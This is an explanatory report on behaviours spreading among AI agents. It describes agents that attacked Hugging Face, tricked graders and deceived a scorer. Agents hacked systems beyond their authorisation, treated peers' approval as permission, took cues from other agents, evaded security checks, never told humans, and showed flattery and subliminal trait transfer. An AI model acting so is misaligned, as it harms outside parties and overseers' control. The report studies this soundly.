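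The subjects of posts have also changed. Exame found that posts about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, while posts about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. References to Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% to 0.7%. The 16.7% is far above Li's 0.51%, presumably because Exame searched for a broader set of words, but both counts show a steep decline. The sharpest changes began in June, three months after the purchase, so Exame does not attribute them to Meta.

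The most popular posts in September were about practical problems, such as approvals that should expire and commands that stay in a queue after an agent has lost permission to run them. Exame also found 651 comments that seemed to contain leaked instructions or drafts. Some began by noting that the user wanted a short, genuine comment.

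## The message board that OpenAI's agents built in 2026

Moltbook gave agents a place to meet, but most of them barely replied to one another. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart. Without any person telling them to, they found a way to communicate, organised themselves over several days and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

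The fullest account of how the agents organised is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over six days, the three studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day in August.

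### From a request for help to 1,200 agents

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and three hours after that, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The board grew partly because OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

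More than half of the messages that METR could classify shared information or ideas, and over a quarter were questions or requests. Only about 5% used terms for organising work, such as plans, claims and orders to wait. About a third addressed a particular agent by name, though METR considers this figure an underestimate. The agents also had long exchanges, offered to check one another's work and teamed up with others that had the same task.

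### Mailboxes, HOLDs and vetoes

During the first evening, agents gave themselves names and began labelling messages as questions, answers or results. Other conventions took longer. On 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent created its own, apparently without having seen the first. It recognised that this was a new convention and told the others where to write. It then tried to answer another agent through a mailbox that agent had not yet created. A third mailbox appeared some eight hours later, and within seven minutes another agent had looked at it and copied the pattern. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

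Like a name in the naming game, a mailbox works only if others use it too. Final results usually don't show how such a convention arose, but the transcripts show that agents running the same model invented the mailbox at least twice and that at least one other agent copied it. Both the similarity between agents and their influence on each other therefore played a part.

To avoid ruining one another's work, agents used the terms HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP much as people do. They used a HOLD to ask others to wait and a VETO to block a proposed step, and an owner was the agent responsible for a shared piece of work. Once, a file owned by agent B disappeared while B was silent. Its teammate D had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, asking, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when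 no one vetoed this. B later thanked D.

D's hesitation is evidence of a norm because D considered what it ought to do, not only what would work. Another agent noticed that many others were violating a HOLD but decided to keep obeying it, which it would not have done if it were merely copying the majority.

The rules were often weak in practice. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that an agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that the agent had "ignored our pause requests". The agents expressed thanks and frustration, but neither account describes them punishing anyone for breaking a HOLD.

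On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages so that others could verify who had written them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent obeyed a signed order without checking the signature.

### The coordinator and its recruiters

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so it could work for much longer before its run ended. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. METR calls the newcomer PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of the name the agent had chosen.

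PHASEONE[big] complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. It issued about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but about 5% by 11 July, when other agents took the lead in the attack on Hugging Face. The other agents were willing to take its orders, though none had elected or appointed it. It had more time than most of them and had inherited the founder's notes.

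Agents did much of this work because they misunderstood how the test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out a general way to produce the right answer to any task without using the flaw. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. They called an agent that had seen such an answer "poisoned", and some tried to keep newcomers from seeing one. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had found their answers, so they could have submitted the ones produced this way and passed.

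This is closer to a subculture than anything on Moltbook, because the group had a belief, a term for those affected by it and a precaution it taught newcomers. The belief came from outside the group, since the agents' instructions also said that other methods would fail, but the group spread it and organised days of work around it.

The belief also made some agents seem expendable. To learn more about the scorer, the group needed agents to run experiments that could crash their own runs or make them fail their tasks. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent agreed to take part but then asked for a two-hour delay. It received the message "you are firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". The "oracle" was probably the information the experiment would provide. The agent reasoned that its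 "gut says don’t throw away" its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". METR believes the agent went through with the experiment but could not confirm this.

Another volunteer agent announced a dangerous experiment, and within ten minutes other agents were warning against repeating it. The volunteer never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. METR found that research on the message board often relied on agents taking such risks.

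But their generosity had limits. The agent that first suggested one of these experiments set it up on its own run, then removed it minutes before submitting its answer, after estimating that it was more likely to ruin the task than to help. The risk was smaller for agents that thought they had already failed.

METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. But by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

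### Why established members joined the attack

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way in, and hundreds then dropped their other projects. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it, though some perhaps only briefly.

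METR had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons they gave. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
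| Follow an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour | 21 |

METR did not check these labels in detail, but the gap between the first row and the last is too large for a few errors to explain. Most agents joined because they thought it might help with tasks, usually including their own, and few mentioned loyalty to the group.

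Agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong, but some accepted other agents' behaviour in place of a person's permission. METR found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that paused because it thought the next step was unauthorised. When a different agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

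The agents also sometimes restrained each other. One proposed writing to a dataset's owner from an email account that the agents had no right to use, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access, and the first complied. The vetoing agent used the name 38148C, so it was apparently the same agent that had earlier opened the way into Hugging Face, despite its objection here to deceiving a person. A few agents refused to take part in the attack at all, including one that called it "clearly unethical."

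### Agents that considered telling a human

METR had a model search all of its transcripts for agents that tried to alert a person, or considered it. The model flagged ten cases, and METR judged three to six of them genuine, which is fewer than one in 200 transcripts. None of these agents acted on the thought.

METR's analysis model gave three main reasons why agents did not report to a person. Some agents regarded reporting as outside their task. Some saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. "We can notify? No user", one reasoned after finding evidence of the break-in. Others reported to the message board instead, including an agent that saw a private key in a log and urgently asked its peers to contain the problem. These reasons come from an AI's summary of a handful of cases, so they show what agents may have been thinking but not how common each reason was.

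Most agents apparently stayed silent because they never considered telling anyone, not because they were plotting against people. Agents put great effort into deceiving the imagined scorer and often tried to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from humans. The clearest signs were the harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face.

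### What survived when OpenAI erased the board

The agents had an earlier board before the July one. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May left a note asking whether anyone had a missing file. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. Forlini (2026), who covered a talk by OpenAI staff in August, reports that the staff traced the breach back to 7 May, while the technical report begins with an agent's failed attempt to get online on 8 May.

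An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff linked the activity to an improvised board but advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI replaced the affected system, erasing every message.

By the evening of 8 July, agents had built two new boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. The practice had returned within two days of the wipe, although the new agents had no old messages to copy. In the hypothetical hospital at the start of this report, by contrast, wiping the shared log before replacing the agents might have ended their habit.

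The agents may have rebuilt the board because their model had learned the practice during training. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier boards existed. OpenAI also found through monitoring that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. If the model did learn the practice in training, then erasing the text that later agents could read would not be enough to stop the practice from spreading, because training had changed the model itself.

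The agents could also have reinvented the practice. The founder inferred from other agents' visible activity that they might have related tasks and be able to read a message. A capable model might make that inference without having learned the practice. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by putting a model trained without such boards in the same situation.

METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered the July board after 13 July and adopted the first group's practice of signing messages, but this fell outside the dates METR was investigating. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI closed the board and stopped the test the next day. Later agents had thus inherited a signing convention and, evidently, tools, but it is less certain that any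 of them inherited the first group's loyalties or its beliefs about the scorer.

### Explanations for the agents' cooperation

#### Training

OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The company believes the unauthorised communication began as an extension of training in which agents were allowed to work together. METR estimates that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Redwood's investigator (Greenblatt, 2026), puts the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 5% of the activity. The number of agents running each model is not known, which limits how well these figures support OpenAI's explanation. If 95% of all the agents in the test ran the main model, its share of the board would not show that it was more inclined to take part.

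The agents' setting made a large difference, so training cannot be the whole explanation. In a later test, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT.

#### Impossible tasks

Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that cannot solve its task has more reason to ask for help and keeps looking for other methods. It also runs longer, which gives it more time to come across the board. OpenAI found that the agents driving the incident had used very large amounts of reasoning.

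The impossible tasks explain why some agents sought help better than they explain why others gave it. The agents' common problem helps explain the giving. Hundreds of them wanted to fool the same scorer, so a method that one agent discovered would work for all of them, and posting it took little effort. Unlike a contributor in a public goods game, an agent could share a discovery and still use it. This may be why METR did not notice free-riding, even though other experiments have found that reasoning models are prone to it.

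#### Reciprocity

A few agents explicitly traded favours, for example by agreeing to watch over each other's files, but METR found that such trades were a very small minority of the activity. Expecting repayment also cannot explain the most self-sacrificing help, because an agent whose run is about to end, unlike a donor in the donor game, has no later partners to reward it. One agent observed that it would never see the results of its experiment and called running it altruistic.

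#### Identification with the group

Agents wrote about their "peers", the "collective" and the "swarm", and one decided, "We should obey collective." Many helped other agents in ways that didn't advance their own tasks. Because nearly all of them ran the same model, they may also have responded to the same appeals in the same way.

The language is poor evidence that the agents identified with the collective, though. They also wrote "we" or "our" when they meant only themselves, as in "Our own utility maybe already near zero." And an agent that obeys the collective may be following instructions without feeling that it belongs. METR points out that agents may have taken requests on the board for orders, and an OpenAI researcher suggested that their training in collaboration could explain this.

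Common interest and a trained readiness to take on work from other agents explain most of what happened. The sacrifices are harder to explain, but many came from agents that believed they had already failed and had a recruiter urging them on. It is still unclear why agents with a large budget also agreed to give up their chance. METR describes one that worried about doing so but let others persuade it and concluded "Sacrifice rational." The cooperation did not depend on selection among the agents, because nobody copied the helpful ones or removed the rest during those few days, although earlier training had reinforced some kinds of cheating.

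### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions in advance and restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR therefore had little opportunity to test OpenAI's explanation, which relies on training runs that only OpenAI has examined. METR also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away after the incident, so it could not repeat the situation with one thing changed, such as a task that could be completed or a way to contact a person.

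Most of the transcripts were very long, so METR left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that a disguised attack was deceptive. METR warns that its account may be too charitable to the agents or may make their coordination look more impressive than it was. This bias is more likely to affect the stories about teams and sacrifices than the message counts.

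OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed METR to print only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, so many others appear as paraphrases. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

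The records are fairly complete. METR traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its collection and estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts as experiments, and METR cannot rule out that it missed subtler changes.

### The wiki board

In early September, outside researchers reported another board, on the German wikis described at the start of this report. Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) names them as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. According to tbreak, the agents first tried to edit the wikis on 11 May, first succeeded on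 24 May, and began addressing one another only in June.

The first attempt came one day before an agent in OpenAI's training runs left the note about a missing file. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was not related to Hugging Face. If the two groups of agents had no contact, they turned to message boards independently while doing different kinds of task, so it is less likely that ExploitGym alone produced the behaviour. But all the agents came from OpenAI, so their training may have been similar. METR notes that incidents at other companies have also involved improvised boards, but does not compare them.

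More boards probably remain undiscovered. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. The next day, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new ones.

### DeepMind's mathematics agents

Agents in a Google DeepMind experiment responded very differently to cheating. As Clark describes it, DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them that their proofs had to be genuine. The agents had a public forum, private messages and a shared library that displayed every successful submission. They could also send complaints to the organisers, but nobody was monitoring these.

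After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a way to trick the automatic grader, and its submission appeared in the library, where others could copy it. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used the trick to pass the remaining 34 problems.

DeepMind sorted the agents by their response. Of the 38 that learned about the trick, nine used it readily, five hesitated before using it, and 24 refused and protested. The other 62 never learned about it because the problems ran out so quickly. Some protesters warned other agents or proposed repairs to the grader, and one announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored fair conditions. The protests had no effect because the agents could not remove a false proof or penalise its author.

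Several differences could explain why so many of DeepMind's agents objected, while OpenAI's agents almost never considered objecting. DeepMind's agents had a place to send complaints, whereas some of OpenAI's saw no way to reach a person. The two groups also ran different models. Incentives may have mattered too. Once a DeepMind agent submitted a false proof, the problem was removed from the pool, and honest agents could no longer solve it. On OpenAI's board, a successful cheat would have helped nearly every agent that read about it, and the harm would have fallen on people outside the group.

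But competition also led some agents to cheat. The five that hesitated at first went on to cheat partly because honest work was losing to the trick. Some had seen false proofs pass the grader and concluded that the warning against cheating was a bluff. Like the agent at OpenAI that continued because its peers were doing so, they judged what they could do by what others were getting away with.

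## Beliefs and traits that spread between chatbots and people

OpenAI's agents could pass on their habits as long as later agents could read what earlier ones left. Such patterns can also spread without a shared workspace. A model may pick one up from another model in conversation, people may carry it from one chat to the next and post it online, and developers may train a new model on text that contains it.

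### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on how the company tested the model) describes what two copies of the model did when they talked without a task. Anthropic connected them with prompts such as "You have complete freedom" and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages representing silence. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

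Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a state that conversations tend to drift into, and says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, write that over 90% of the conversations ended in bliss. In the system card, that figure applies only to conversations that discussed consciousness, and the share that turned spiritual is given as "most".

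The set-up contributed to the result. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks and before saying anything mystical. But the state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which Claude had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that training made Claude friendly and open-minded, which gave it a slight bias towards spiritual subjects, and that each reply amplified the bias. If every reply carried the theme 10% more strongly than the last, the theme would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. A second speaker may not be necessary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that single GPT, Claude and Gemini models also claimed to have experiences when prompts kept directing their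 attention to their own processing. These claims are milder than spiritual bliss, but they suggest that the conversation amplified something each copy already had, so the bliss state is only partly emergent.

Later Claude models also drift when they have nothing to do, but they end up elsewhere. Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview and sorted them by how they ended:

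| Model | Type of ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Anthropic found no conversations that ended in a blissful state with any Claude model from the 4.5 generation onward. But in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached this state in 60-message conversations, as did models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

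Differences between the two tests could explain the conflict. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told each model that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent, which invites talk about being an AI. They also counted "symbolic compression" as bliss, which might include emoji exchanges that Anthropic counts separately. They used Sonnet 4.5 itself as the judge and ran only five of these conversations per model. The results are therefore better evidence that the state occurs in several companies' models than of how common it is.

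### What a conversation passes on

One model can also pick up another's habits. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into numbers representing its meaning, as in the Moltbook research on socialisation, and compared a model's final replies after debating a copy of itself with its final replies after debating a different model. For example, if two models' final replies are 10 units apart when each debates itself but 6 units apart when they debate each other, the gap has shrunk by 40%.

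Influence between models was often uneven. Claude Haiku changed relatively little but strongly influenced its partners, which adopted its habit of commenting on the discussion itself. Anthropic independently found the same habit in Haiku 4.5, where half of the model's conversations with itself were mainly about the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. In a mixed population, a few models as influential as Claude Haiku could have an outsized effect on the group's style, though a 20-turn debate can't show whether the influence lasts.

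Conversations can also change the beliefs a model states afterwards. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a questionnaire after placing a finished conversation in their context. These models were more likely than models with no conversation in their context to endorse moral relativism and a conscious nature, and less likely to explain the world mechanistically. They also described the world as better and safer, which brought their answers closer to the human average.

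After these conversations, the models answered a larger share of harmful requests safely, and the gain was larger when the conversation had ended in bliss. However, the blissful conversations came mostly from different models than the others, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's model safer, so any long, calm conversation might have a similar effect.

All of these changes lasted only while the text stayed in the model's context. A new conversation would start without them unless somebody copied the text across or trained a model on it. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, trained a model on such text.

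### Truth Terminal and its token

In March 2024, Ayrey launched Infinite Backrooms, a website where two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talked to each other endlessly. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of the events, says that his prompt told them to explore freely and gave them a "safeword" in case things became too strange. It also says that he had first fine-tuned Claude on material from the forum 4chan, but DL News does not mention this and describes the chatbots only as two instances of Claude Opus.

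Some of the conversations produced a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. Ayrey picked out the conversations that interested him and, with help from another copy of Claude, wrote a paper about religions invented by language models. He then fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models on the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations. The resulting chatbot, Truth Terminal, began posting on X on 17 June.

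The bot wrote fairly ordinary jokes and musings for almost three weeks. In early July, after it mentioned 4chan and a user wrote to it about "deep shitposts", it began promoting a "Goatse Singularity". The reconstruction compares it to a sleeper agent, a model with hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. But the trigger is a guess based on the order of the posts, and the bot was trained on a paper about the creed, so it is not surprising that it eventually brought it up.

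The journalist Burt Helm reports that the bot had only a few dozen followers at first. Then the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began talking to it publicly, and in July he gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, which went to Ayrey's crypto wallet. The bot had also proposed a token that only people who interacted with it enough could buy. In response, users began "farming" interactions with it, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*.

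On 10 October, somebody else created a token called GOAT and drew the bot's attention to it. Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token, and 12 minutes later it said yes. In *Truth Terminal*, a podcast from their investment firm, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) put GOAT's value at $300 million on 22 October. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* gives $450 million, and the reconstruction, written in November, gives over $1 billion. These figures are the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so buyers need not have spent that much. The bot's wallet held more than $500,000 in October.

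According to the reconstruction, AI can manipulate markets. The bot's endorsements did seem to move prices, since another token rose by 30% within hours of a brief one. But people were involved at every stage. Ayrey chose the conversations, trained the bot and asked for the endorsement, an anonymous developer made the token, and traders bought it. Like Moltbook's Crustafarianism, the creed was a joke that people had reasons to repeat. Ayrey observed that the coin created "an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide".

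The creed began between two copies of one model, but unlike the blissful conversations at Anthropic, it spread to another company's model, Truth Terminal, through Ayrey's training data. Removing the original website afterwards would not have removed the creed from Truth Terminal's weights.

### Spiral personas

Truth Terminal had one owner and a large audience, but in 2025 Adele Lopez described a pattern that appeared in many people's private chats at once. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found people posting on behalf of chatbot personas that claimed to be sentient. Lopez called them spiral personas because they had similar interests, especially spirals and recursion.

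The personas encouraged their users to serve the personas' apparent interests, including by "awakening" others. Users posted manifestos about AI rights, along with seed prompts that other people could paste into a chatbot to produce a similar persona. A persona could thus spread without the chatbots ever contacting each other, when someone pasted a prompt into their own chat, liked the result and reposted the prompt.

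Lopez writes that psychosis was the exception among these users and that many cases were fairly benign, though most still seemed parasitic to her. She also offered to archive personas for people who wanted to end an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot but still cared about it.

Her evidence shows that the pattern existed, because strangers posted texts with the same unusual themes. It is much weaker evidence of how common the pattern was, because she examined people who posted publicly, and they may differ from those who had similar chats and told no one. Public posts also rarely include the whole conversation, so a reader can't tell whether the chatbot or the user introduced the spiral. Some posters may have been writing fiction.

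The shared themes do not prove that the personas copied one another either. The persona most closely associated with Lopez's cases came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but spirals also appeared in another company's model. Claude Opus 4 used the spiral emoji in 16.5% of its conversations with itself. Both models had learned from human writing on mysticism, where spirals are common. Researchers could test for copying by giving some new chats a seed prompt and others an equally mystical text that nobody had circulated. If both groups produced spiral personas equally often, the seed prompt would matter little.

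#### Flattery and role-play

Flattery could bring out one of these personas in an ordinary chat, much as two copies of Claude led each other into expressions of bliss. A user asks whether the chatbot has an inner self, and the chatbot praises the question and plays along. This encourages the user to ask for more, and each reply builds on the last. The user can break this loop by doubting the chatbot or leaving, but its constant agreement gives them less reason to do either.

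GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it made the model too sycophantic. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an opinion post written with AI assistance, claims that OpenAI's safety team had flagged the problem before release and that users who tested the flattering version came back more often. If so, the company had a commercial reason to keep a trait that also helped the personas. But the post is a weak source for what happened inside OpenAI, and it does not show that the update caused the personas.

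Role-play can have the same effect without flattery. A chatbot that receives a solemn text about an awakening spirit will often continue in the same style, as it would with a story. The user may regard this as play, but the chatbot's output looks the same as it would if the user were serious, so a stranger who later finds the text may take it literally.

#### After GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model again in February 2026. According to the opinion post, a "Keep4o" movement campaigned for the model, and some users sent death threats to OpenAI employees in the model's words.

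The protests show that people were attached to GPT-4o, but many of them may have just liked its tone or used it for work, so they shouldn't all be counted as carriers of a spiral persona. The withdrawal could still show what the personas depended on. If they depended on GPT-4o's particular habits, new seed prompts should have become rare after it disappeared. Users should have revived the same personas in other chatbots if the texts were enough. *Persona Parasitology* describes the personas as spreading between models as well as users, which supports the second explanation, but counting new posts before and after each withdrawal would give better evidence.

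### Owls in strings of numbers

Manifestos on public websites can end up in the training data of later models, which may then learn the persona from the content of the text. Developers could try to filter out such texts, but Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this may not always be enough, because a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. They call this subliminal learning.

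In their best-known experiment, the researchers started with two copies of GPT-4.1 nano. They told one copy, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers in the required format. They then trained the other copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

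*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives a similar example with cats, where the student sometimes wrote "Purrfect!" as well as naming the animal. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour this way, so the effect isn't limited to harmless preferences.

#### Why the base model matters

The student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, but it does this by changing weights that also affect its other answers. A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why this pushes it towards the teacher. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change d in the teacher's weights makes it like owls. Let J describe how the model's numbers respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's numbers then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change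 by

$$s = \eta J^{\top} J d$$

To see whether this step points in the same direction as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

$$s \cdot d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. If the change affects the numbers at all, the student moves at least partly towards it, so it may start to like owls.

The argument only works if both models have the same J, which requires them to start from the same or very similar weights. In a different base model, the weights that reproduce the same numbers may have nothing to do with owls. In the experiments, the trait usually did not pass between different base models. It did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which started from the same weights, according to an OpenAI developer.

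The proof covers only one small training step, does not show how large the effect is, and assumes a teacher with altered weights, whereas the owl teacher had only a prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This is compatible with the proof, since the push towards the teacher could exist in all training but be too weak to notice in most. The paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so it does not establish what caused the original GPT results.

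If the effect does depend on LoRA, a company that uses LoRA to fine-tune a model on its own outputs faces more risk than one that trains a new model on text from the web. There can also be good reasons to reuse model outputs. For example, Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that developers might train a model to keep the safer behaviour it showed after long conversations. Subliminal learning is a reason to check what else such training would pass on.

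### Did the patterns benefit at people's expense?

Calling a persona a parasite implies that it spreads because of traits that harm its users, not just that it spreads and some users suffer. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that users may see themselves as helping fellow sentient beings, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. A persona that appeals to people's kindness could still seriously harm them, so both descriptions can be true, and the users' motives can't settle whether the persona is a parasite.

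In a hypothetical case, two seed prompts produce equally pleasant personas, but one persona also tells users to distrust their friends and recruit strangers. Each new user of the recruiting prompt brings in an average of 1.2 others over the following month and then stops recruiting, while each new user of the other prompt brings in 0.8. If both prompts start with the same number of new users, after six months the recruiting prompt will be gaining about 11 times as many as the other. This would be selection. "Parasite" would be a fair description if the instructions that made the prompt spread also caused its users to lose more friends, money or sleep, but a prompt that spread only because people enjoyed it more would be closer to a popular song.

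Lopez's posts show personas generating requests to be spread, but they do not show that those with more insistent requests spread further or did more harm. Comparing users with non-users would not help much, because lonely or unwell people may be more likely to seek out such a persona. GPT-4o's withdrawal offers a better test, because users lost the model on a date they had not chosen. Researchers could check whether the heaviest users slept more, spent less on chatbots and saw more of their friends afterwards, or whether losing the persona made them worse off.

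The other cases fit the description less well. No humans spread spiritual bliss in Anthropic's tests, and the owl preference passed through data without anyone promoting it. Truth Terminal's creed did benefit from its token, because holders had a financial reason to talk about it. Those who bought early and sold near the top profited from spreading the joke, while the people who bought from them lost money. Token trades are public, so researchers could check whether the accounts that promoted GOAT most made or lost money.

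## Pricing agents that keep prices high

AI agents that sell ordinary goods can also enrich some people at the expense of others by charging more than they could in a competitive market. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when software arrives at high prices that nobody designed it to charge. Some researchers avoid the term because collusion has a specific legal meaning, and the agents may not have agreed on anything.

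### The Bertrand game

In the Bertrand game, sellers set their prices at the same time and buyers go to the cheapest. Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost each of them $10, and buyers want 200 − 10p units at a price of p dollars. If both sellers charge $15, each sells 25 units and earns $125. A seller that drops to $14.90 gets all the customers, sells 51 units and earns about $250, while its rival earns nothing. The rival has the same reason to go lower, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to $10.

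A shared price floor of $15 stops this at the buyers' expense. They would have bought 100 units at $10. At $15 they buy 50 and pay $5 more for each, which moves $250 from buyers to sellers. Buyers also go without the other 50 units, which they valued at between $10 and $15, or $2.50 above cost on average, so they lose another $125. Buyers lose $375 in total, but sellers gain only $250, because no one gets the $125 of value from the unsold units.

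### From trial and error to language models

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can learn to keep prices high on their own. The programs used Q-learning, which tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each. They learned to punish a rival that cut its price and then return to the high price. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them.

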